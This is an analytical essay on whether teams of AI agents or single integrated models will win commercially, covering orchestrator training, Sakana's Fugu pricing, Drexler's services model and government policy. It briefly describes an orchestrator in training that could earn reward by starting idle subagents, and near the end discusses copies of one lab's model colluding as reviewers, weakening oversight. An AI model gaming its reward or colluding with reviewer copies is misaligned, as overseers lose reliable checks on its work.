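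Copies of a model that share discoveries while they work may have an advantage that is harder to reproduce with one agent. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave copies a shared folder for exchanging findings but no fixed roles. On the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, a team of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents matched the success rate of four times as many independent agents. This advantage grew with team size, and a team reliably solved one task that no single agent could solve.

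In another test, four communicating copies of GPT-5.6 Sol tried to write the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits. Their program took up 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent attempts and 2,461 for the best human solution. Progress on these tasks is easy to measure, so an agent can quickly tell whether another agent's discovery is useful. Park and colleagues report that independent agents may do better when progress is hard to measure or computation is limited.

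### Training a model to lead a team

Labs can also train a model to delegate. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly to coordinate subagents, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is the best-documented case. It was the only industrial system reviewed in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (May 2026) whose developer had openly described training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

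Moonshot AI trains only the orchestrator. The subagents run on earlier saved versions of the model, whose weights stay frozen. If Moonshot trained all the agents together, it would be hard to tell which agent was responsible for a result, because a team can succeed despite one bad subagent or fail despite many good ones. With frozen subagents, the orchestrator can treat their reports much like search results and learn how best to obtain and use them. Moonshot starts with small subagents to make training more efficient and later switches to larger ones.

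The reward has three parts:

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures how good the final result is. An orchestrator in training tends to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse, so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it for starting subagents. But it could then earn rewards by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. During training, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ gradually fall to zero, so only $r_{\text{perf}}$ remains at the end.

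Moonshot AI also limits the number of critical steps, which measure how long the user has to wait. If the orchestrator takes $m_t$ steps in stage $t$ and subagent $i$ takes $s_{t,i}$, the total over $T$ stages is

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(m_t+\max_i s_{t,i}\bigr).$$

Each stage counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and starts three subagents that take 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 critical steps. Dividing the same work into 20, 21 and 21 steps would reduce the count to 22. This encourages an even division of work but doesn't limit the total number of steps, so a fast swarm can still use a lot of compute.

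The training tasks included broad searches and long documents that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limits. The prompts included no instructions to work in parallel. But because Moonshot chose tasks that favour parallel work, this training may be less useful for teaching an orchestrator when to leave a task to one agent.

The swarm scored higher than a single K2.5 agent on all three benchmarks:

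| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's in-house swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

Most of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp doesn't require a swarm. When the single agent could discard its accumulated history each time its context filled up, it scored 74.9%, which cut the swarm's lead to 3.5 points. The single agent didn't have this option on WideSearch, and Moonshot AI counted any task that overran its context as a failure, so the 6.3-point lead there may also overstate the swarm's advantage. Moonshot designed the third benchmark to reward parallel work.

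The time savings are more convincing. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, with the largest savings at the highest target scores. Moonshot says that K2.5's successor, K2.6, can direct up to 300 subagents, three times as many as K2.5.

Small models can also learn to lead teams. *Orchestra-o1* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to delegate questions that involve text, images, audio and video. The method rewards individual decisions, such as which subagent or tool to use, by comparing them with good examples. The model scored 30.0% on the OmniGAIA benchmark, where the previous best open-source agent had scored 20.8%. The same framework scored about 73% when GPT-5 led the team, so training in delegation did not make up for the small model's much lower capability.

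Changing the harness instead of the model seems to improve delegation only slightly. In *MULTILOOP* (Gottesman, Yona et al., 2026), a study from Tel Aviv University and Google Research, a coding agent repeatedly rewrote the harness of a team of research agents running on Gemini 3 Flash. Before the rewrites, the team answered 67.3% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 68.7% for a single agent. Afterwards, the team answered 71.9% fully correctly.

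Most of that improvement came from a new tool for downloading files and stricter rules for formatting answers, both of which could also help a single agent. The rewritten team also took more subagent steps per question, 250 instead of 152. Poor delegation, such as running tasks in parallel when one depended on another, remained a common error. Gottesman and colleagues suggest that fixing it may take better models or optimisation aimed at delegation. The same procedure lowered the single agent's score to 65.5%, because it added a rule that cut off long tool outputs. The fairer comparison is therefore with the original single agent, which the team beat by 3.2 points.

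### From the 2025 dispute to fewer subagents

In June 2025, Anthropic and Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, published seemingly opposite advice. Anthropic described the success of its multi-agent research system and, according to Lyu and colleagues, reported that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in the system's performance. Cognition's *Don't Build Multi-Agents* argued that agents working in parallel can't see each other's decisions, so the parts they produce may not fit together.

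The two companies disagreed less than this suggests, because they were considering different kinds of work. Research subagents mostly read, and if two of them reach different conclusions, the lead agent can compare their reports. Coding subagents write parts of one program, which can break if their decisions conflict. Anthropic also said in its report that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

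Later evidence partly supports Cognition. Lyu and colleagues found that a team's code could break where modules depended on each other. Opus tends to write a shared contract before delegating, which is one way to prevent this. In the web application test, its teams matched or exceeded the single agent's score, within the margin of error, but took longer and cost much more.

Anthropic now advises many customers to use fewer subagents. Its *Building agents* (October 2026) describes companies that gave each department or type of problem its own subagent, so the system copied the organisation chart. One company's customer service agent had a dozen specialist subagents, which made it slow and its tone inconsistent. Across several such deployments, a single agent with skills (instructions it loads only when needed) often produced better results than the team, frequently faster and at lower cost.

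*Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) also reports, from the same article, that one customer's system became about twice as fast. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, so outsiders can't check these comparisons. But Anthropic sells tokens, and agent teams use more of them, so it has little reason to exaggerate the case for single agents.

Anthropic still recommends subagents when a crowded context measurably lowers performance, when tasks can run in parallel in disposable contexts, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. It also considers them useful for checking work and for giving parts of a system different permissions, and it still uses them in its own research system.

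The subagents that Anthropic advises customers to remove are mostly permanent specialists with fixed fields, the closest equivalent in these products to the specialists in a patchwork AGI. Codex and Kimi create temporary subagents. The lead agent assigns their roles when a task arrives, and a general model can fill any role.

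## Whether a distributed path could win commercially without mandates

Frontier labs already sell teams of agents, so teams of some kind will find customers. But for the patchwork hypothesis to hold without a legal mandate, general capability would have to come from a market of narrower agents, and buyers would have to choose that market on quality and price.

A distributed market could win by handling most of the tasks that people give to AI, by earning most of the revenue, or by being the first place where new capabilities appear. Suppose 90 of every 100 tasks are simple enough for a small model at one cent each, and the other ten need a frontier model at one dollar each. The small models handle 90% of the tasks but account for only $0.90 of the $10.90 that customers spend, or about 8%.

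Revenue matters because it pays for training the next models. The share of tasks matters to an overseer who wants most AI work to pass through transactions that someone can log. But having small agents do most routine work, such as answering customer emails, helps little if a single model reaches a dangerous capability first.

### The case for many services

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that customers pay for specific services, such as a translation, a spacecraft design or a proof, and that no single service needs every skill an AI could have. Developers were already combining separate components for vision, planning and speech into larger products. He expected this to continue up to superintelligent systems, with the development of new services becoming one of the services.

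Drexler argued that developers can test a stable component once and reuse it in many products, and that competing suppliers can offer the same service and check each other's work. Optimising a component for one task also removes computation that the task doesn't need. Because this approach grows out of ordinary research and development, it doesn't have to wait for a breakthrough. He concluded that the practical incentives for building an AGI that acts as a single agent "appear surprisingly weak".

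However, Drexler was comparing AI services with a self-modifying agent that had broad goals of its own. A frontier model that answers whatever a customer asks is closer to one of his services. His abstract model describes what AI systems do and leaves open how developers build them, and he considered it compatible with end-to-end training. He could therefore be right about services even if customers got all of them from one end-to-end trained model. In a later update, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he wrote that his model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated.

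Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model is too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough. This demand supports many specialised agents, and progress then comes largely from better routers. Tomašev and colleagues say specialised models may still cost slightly less even if frontier models become much cheaper.

They also say the network's growth depends on transaction costs, the expense of putting agents to work. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents connect to tools and to each other, reduce these costs. Adoption could still be slow at first, as it was with electricity and information technology, because companies have to reorganise before they see the benefit. If connecting agents becomes almost free, adoption could suddenly speed up.

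A rough calculation shows why transaction costs matter so much. Let $g$ be the general model's price per task, $s$ the specialist's price, $v$ the cost of handing over and checking each task, and $F$ the one-off cost of setting up the specialist. If the results are equally good, the specialist saves money only after

$$N=\frac{F}{g-s-v}$$

tasks. With invented prices of $0.50 for the general model and $0.10 for the specialist, $0.05 for checking and $20,000 for setup, the company breaks even after about 57,000 tasks. A large company would probably go ahead.

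If the price of both models falls by 90%, the specialist is still five times cheaper, but it saves only four cents per task, less than the five cents that checking costs. The company then never breaks even, however many tasks it has. A specialist that saves only a little per task may therefore lose, unless handovers and checks get cheaper about as fast as the models do. General models are getting cheaper. In the Ruby on Rails test described earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 cost about half as much as Fable 5 and scored slightly higher.

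### The case for integration

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after Drexler's report, says the report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. Its author had read the report as describing companies that train a new model from scratch for each task. With a foundation model, a developer can often create a new service by writing a prompt or doing a little extra training. The model already has the broad knowledge and reasoning that are expensive to develop, and that cost is shared by every service built on it.

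Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives another reason to expect integration, although it compares AIs that act on their own with AIs that only advise people. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the decision more than twice as fast. As the AI improves, the company gains more by removing the person. Similarly, in "advanced chess", where people played with the help of chess programs, the human players at first added a lot, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

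This argument counts against a market in which people direct and check the work, but not against teams of agents in general, since a team can be just as autonomous as a single agent. Tomašev and colleagues describe directing and checking as the main human role in a mature agent economy. Peter McCluskey raised the same problem with Drexler's proposal. If people have to approve each step in a search for a cancer cure, the cure might arrive hours or months later than from an agent working alone.

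Branwen's second argument is that an AI that can choose its own training data, computing time and tools should learn better than one with fixed choices, and that each further layer it controls gives it more to improve. Applied to teams, this favours a lab that owns the orchestrator, the workers and the tools, because it can adjust them together, while a company that buys services from others can adjust only its own part. But labs may not be using this advantage fully yet. Moonshot AI, for example, owns every part of its Kimi K2.5 swarm but trains only the orchestrator.

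The economist Robin Hanson took Drexler's side in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, using the theory of why companies make some things and buy others. Companies tend to do better making something in-house when it has to fit closely with their main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, smaller suppliers tend to be more efficient. Hanson notes that people have long overestimated how easy it is to run huge companies, and that beginning programmers make the same mistake about large unstructured programs. He expects AI systems of much larger scope to need a lot of internal structure.

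This theory fits the experiments described earlier quite well. A company can easily hire an outside service to extract revenue figures from filings, because it can specify the result and check it. Buying half of a program is harder when the other half is still changing. The agent teams did well on financial research and had trouble with tightly connected code, so a market in separate services is most likely to develop around work like financial research.

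Two critics whom Hanson quotes expect integrated systems to win eventually. One argues that a single system is more efficient than separate services that need similar abilities, and that combining modules for an unfamiliar task itself takes a broad understanding of the world. The other, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, thought that structured services would arrive before a general agent because they need less computation, but that the general agent would then outperform them at most tasks, so services could lose an early lead in the market.

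### Buying from competitors

An orchestrator that uses rival frontier models has a further problem, because its suppliers also sell to its customers. Sakana AI's Fugu, whose prices are public, is a good example. Until January 5, 2027, customers of the basic Fugu pay a single rate based on the top-tier model involved, according to Sakana AI's *Pricing*. Sakana AI says this is the top-tier model in the customer's pool of permitted models, so adding a cheap model doesn't reduce the bill. After that date, the basic Fugu will have fixed prices.

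| Product | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu, from January 5, 2027 | $5 | $0.25 | $25 |
| Fugu Ultra v2 | $5 | $0.50 | $30 |
| Fugu Max | $2 | $0.25 | $6 |

(Fugu and Fugu Ultra cost more when the context is longer than about 272,000 tokens.)

The change moves a risk from the customer to Sakana. At present, the customer's rate rises if the most expensive supplier in the pool raises its price. From January, Sakana will absorb the increase until it changes its own prices. Customers who have limited their pool to a cheap model will lose out because they will pay the same as everyone else.

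To see how much a supplier's decisions could matter, consider a request with 100,000 new input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. At Fugu's January prices, the customer pays $0.75. The other figures are invented. Suppose a frontier lab also charges $0.75 for this request but spends only $0.25 running the model. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and host, costs $0.15. Using the orchestrator to choose between them costs $0.03.

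| Who handles the requests | Average cost per request | Left from $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, frontier model only | $0.78 | −$0.03 |
| Orchestrator, 40% to the open model | $0.54 | $0.21 |
| The same, after the lab raises its price by 20% | $0.63 | $0.12 |
| The lab itself | $0.25 | $0.50 |

The orchestrator loses money on every request that only the frontier model can handle. It profits from requests it can send to the cheaper model without the customer noticing. With fixed prices, it therefore has a reason to use a cheaper model even when a better one would help, and Sakana doesn't tell customers which model handled a request. Customers can still judge the results, and they would leave a company that cut quality too far.

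The lab can also pressure the orchestrator without raising its price. Suppose it charges $0.50 per request in its own application but still charges outside developers $0.75. The lab still has $0.25 left per request. If the orchestrator matches the $0.50 price, it loses $0.04 per request, and it would have to send 47% of requests to the open model to break even. Economists call this a margin squeeze. If the lab offered everyone the $0.50 price, the orchestrator would have $0.11 left per request and could compete.

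These figures overstate the lab's advantage, because the lab also has to pay for training the model out of its $0.50, an expense the orchestrator avoids. The orchestrator may get a volume discount, and labs with similar models have to compete for its business. The squeeze is therefore most dangerous when one lab is clearly ahead and an orchestrator can't match its quality without using its model.

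Sakana AI has been making its model pool less dependent on any one lab. In September, it said that Fugu Ultra v2 draws on open and specialised models and doesn't rely on individual proprietary frontier models. If the system can keep up its scores this way, Sakana avoids much of the supplier problem. But it then has to get frontier results from weaker models, which is harder than choosing well among the best ones.

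Switching between models also loses the saving from cached input, because a new worker has to process the history from the beginning. At Fugu's January prices, 100,000 tokens of history cost $0.025 as cached input but would cost $0.50 as new input. An orchestrator that changes workers at every turn can lose its price advantage this way, whoever pays for the extra processing.

Fugu Ultra's customers also pay for the tokens its agents read and write out of their sight. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens would cost $0.11 without them. If the agents read another 30,000 tokens and write another 12,000, the bill rises to $0.62. *Fugu Max*, a page on the model reseller OpenRouter, says that Fugu Max charges for these orchestration tokens too. Sakana advertises that Fugu Max's output price is 40% to 60% lower than those of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. A 40%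 saving disappears if Fugu Max needs 1.67 times as many output tokens as the other model for the same task, and a 60% saving disappears at 2.5 times.

Suppliers control access as well as price. When Sakana AI launched Fugu in June, it left Fable 5 and Mythos Preview out of the pool because they weren't publicly accessible. Their developer, Anthropic, could already use them in its own multi-agent systems. While a lab keeps a model unreleased, an outside orchestrator can hardly be first to offer a new capability unless its team of models can do something the unreleased model can't. Even after a public release, Sakana takes about two weeks to update Fugu, which gives the lab's own products a head start.

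### What adoption shows

The best-known recent evidence that companies want cheaper alternatives comes from the Republican chairs of two US House committees, who found that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

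The chairs consider this trend a security risk and want to restrict it, so they have a reason to make it look large. Named companies are good evidence that serious businesses use these models, but a few examples can't establish the models' share of tasks or spending.

Counts of open-weight users are also weak evidence of modularity, because they group together three kinds of company. The first replaces an expensive model with a cheap open-weight one and still has a single-agent system. The second sends easy requests to the cheap model and hard ones to a frontier model, so its system is modular, but each request still goes to only one model. The third has several models work on the same task, and it is the only one with a multi-agent team.

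Besides its orchestrator, Fugu Max, Sakana AI sells Namazu, a single specialised model for Japanese that it says it built on open models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. On December 1, Namazu's price rose from $0.95 to $1.90 per million input tokens and from $4 to $6 per million output tokens. The new prices are almost exactly the same as Fugu Max's, though Fugu Max also charges for its orchestration tokens. The same open models can therefore support specialised models, orchestrators and cheap general assistants, and growth in their supply doesn't favour any one of these.

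Cheap open models make routing more valuable. A router can save a lot when one model costs a fifth as much as another and can handle most requests, but very little when the two cost nearly the same. This supports the part of Tomašev and colleagues' argument about routers, but a lab can also build a router into its own product, using only its own models.

There is less direct evidence of demand for orchestrators. Sakana AI says close to 500 people took part in Fugu's trial before the June launch, and it publishes anonymous praise from some of them. The trial shows interest in the product, but not that customers will keep paying for it. Subscriptions cost $20 to $200 a month, but those prices don't show how many people subscribe.

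How far open models lag behind the frontier affects how long a lab can charge extra for a new capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

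Both estimates come from independent analysts, which makes them better evidence than a seller's comparison. But they measure different things, and an average across benchmarks can hide large differences between kinds of work. Raschka compares public models, so his figure also leaves out anything the labs haven't released.

With a lag this short, open models could take over most tasks in time. A task that only a frontier model can do today may be within reach of an open model within months, and buyers can then choose on price. But the lag also makes it hard for open models to be first, because a team of them would have to gain more from working together than frontier models improve in three months, or in six or seven where the gap is wider. Fugu Ultra v2's scores without the newest frontier models suggest this may be possible on some benchmarks, though the doubts described earlier about tools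 and undisclosed workers still apply.

### Governments already influence the market

Even without mandates for distributed systems, the government already influences the AI market. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on July 1.

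Sakana AI launched Fugu that month and used the withdrawal to promote it. Sakana said that depending on one company's models was a serious weakness for an organisation or a country, and that Fugu could send work to other models if one provider restricted access.

A company can estimate what the protection is worth. Suppose its product earns $100,000 a day with one frontier model, and it expects a 5% chance each year of losing that model for 19 days, the length of the June withdrawal. Its expected loss is $95,000 a year. If a backup could preserve 80% of the earnings, it would be worth up to $76,000 a year.

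But the company doesn't need an orchestrator for this. It could contract with a second provider and write a short program that switches when the first one fails. An orchestrator has the advantage if the backup is hard to test and maintain, or if the company already wants several models to work together. The hedge also can't replace a capability that only the withdrawn model had.

Sakana AI's promise of frontier capability "without the risk of export controls" is too strong, because the three June workers described earlier all came from American companies. An order against one would leave the other two, but a broader order could remove all three. A pool protects well only if the same event is unlikely to affect every member, so open-weight models that a company can host itself are a better hedge than another American lab's model.

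A customer who chooses Fugu to avoid depending on one lab also depends on Sakana AI. According to OpenRouter, Fugu Max has only one host, so no other provider can offer it if Sakana's service fails. A single open-weight model can be safer in this respect because several companies can host it.

Other policies work against modular systems. The House chairs want to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would rule out some of the cheapest models an orchestrator could use for those customers. Sakana AI isn't offering Fugu in the European Economic Area while it works to comply with data protection and other EU rules. A provider probably has more to explain to regulators if its system may pass a customer's data to several companies instead of one.

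### What a mandate would have to change

A government that wanted distributed systems to win could ban the alternative, pay the difference in cost, or change the terms on which companies buy from each other. Several proposals touch on these options but have other aims.

Hanson suggests the last option for anyone who fears very large AI companies. He would first reduce the advantages large companies already have, which include patent pools, the fixed cost of complying with regulation, and taxes and rules that apply to exchanges between companies but not within them. He also mentions the lack of common-carrier rules, which require a network's owner to serve everyone on similar terms.

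A common-carrier rule would directly address the margin squeeze. In the earlier example, the lab couldn't charge its own users $0.50 and the orchestrator $0.75. It would have to charge both $0.50, and the orchestrator would keep $0.11 per request instead of losing $0.04. The rule would also have to cover early access and speed, or the lab could favour its own products in those ways. And it could hardly require the lab to sell a model it considers too dangerous to release, so the lab would keep its lead in the newest capabilities.

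The House chairs come closer to proposing a subsidy, since they want the United States to build up its own open models. That would give an orchestrator more workers that no lab can withdraw, but it would help single-agent systems just as much, for the reasons described above.

Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for markets of agents, mainly for safety. Agents would trade in a controlled environment, reach outside data through approved gateways, and need a person's approval before their payments or code affected real systems. These rules would govern a network of agents but would not require anyone to build general capability that way. They could even make people less likely to do so, because gateways and approvals add to the transaction costs that, according to the paper, limit how dense the network becomes. A government would have to impose similar checks on single models to avoid giving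 them an advantage.

Restrictions on autonomy would not necessarily favour modular systems. RAND, the US research organisation, has modelled the economic effects of limiting AI to tools that assist people, compared with allowing agents that do tasks at least as well as humans and can replicate themselves. A rule limiting AI to assistive tools would ban a team of small agents that acted on their own but permit one enormous end-to-end trained model, as long as it only gave advice.

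A government could subsidize the difference in cost, but this works only if the distributed system can produce the same result as the single model. If the single model does a task for $1.00 and the distributed system needs $1.30, a subsidy of $0.30 per task closes the gap. For a billion tasks a year, that is $300 million. If the distributed system can't do the task, no subsidy will make a customer choose it. The government would also have to keep adjusting the subsidy as prices changed.

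A ban would need a legal definition of what counts as one model, and labs would have every reason to build systems that fall just outside it. A lab could divide a network into parts that are useless separately, or train several copies together and call them a team. Either system would be modular on paper, but one company would still train and control all of it.

A further objection is that if integrated systems are better, a country that bans them gives an advantage to countries that don't. Branwen similarly argues that regulation and fear of accidents may slow the adoption of autonomous agents, but the economic pressure to adopt them remains. Even Drexler, who thought the practical incentives for AGI agents were weak, expected people to build them "unless actively prevented", because so many dream of doing so.

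### Many agents, one owner

Whether a system has several agents and whether several companies control it are separate questions, as the products already on sale make clear.

| | One company controls it | Control is spread more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | A frontier model that only its developer hosts | An open-weight model that many companies host and modify |
| Team of agents | Subagents in Claude Code or Codex | Separate companies' agents trading with each other |

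Fugu falls between the two lower cells. Several companies may own its worker models, but Sakana AI alone trains the orchestrator, sets the price and decides which models the customer can use. If Fugu became the main way to buy AI, some power would shift from the labs to Sakana.

Drexler's own report gives a reason to expect concentration. If $N$ copies of an agent share what they learn, the developer gathers experience $N$ times as fast and can spread the cost of training over all of them. The company with the most users then gathers the most experience. His example was self-driving cars, but the same could apply to office or coding agents. A market could offer thousands of specialised services and still have only a few companies training the models behind them.

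Readers commenting on the 2023 post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* disagreed about whether many copies of GPT-4 should count as many AIs. One argued that the copies were effectively one system, since they shared the same weights, memories and mostly the same values, and only a few labs made such models. The post's author replied that a general model could still support specialised services, just as generally capable people do specialised jobs. Both agreed that millions of modified models with different owners would look more like Drexler's world, and the reader who had counted the copies as one system already saw some of this among smaller open models.

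The difference matters for safety because Drexler's case depends partly on independent checks. In his model, separately developed systems review each other's proposals, and their diversity makes collusion harder. A team of copies from one lab lacks that diversity, so a single mistake in training can affect both the agents and their reviewers.

Teams of agents could therefore win commercially without changing who controls AI. If the labs' own teams are the best product, the labs will still own the models, keep the logs and decide who gets access. An outside overseer would have more messages to inspect, but only if the labs shared them.
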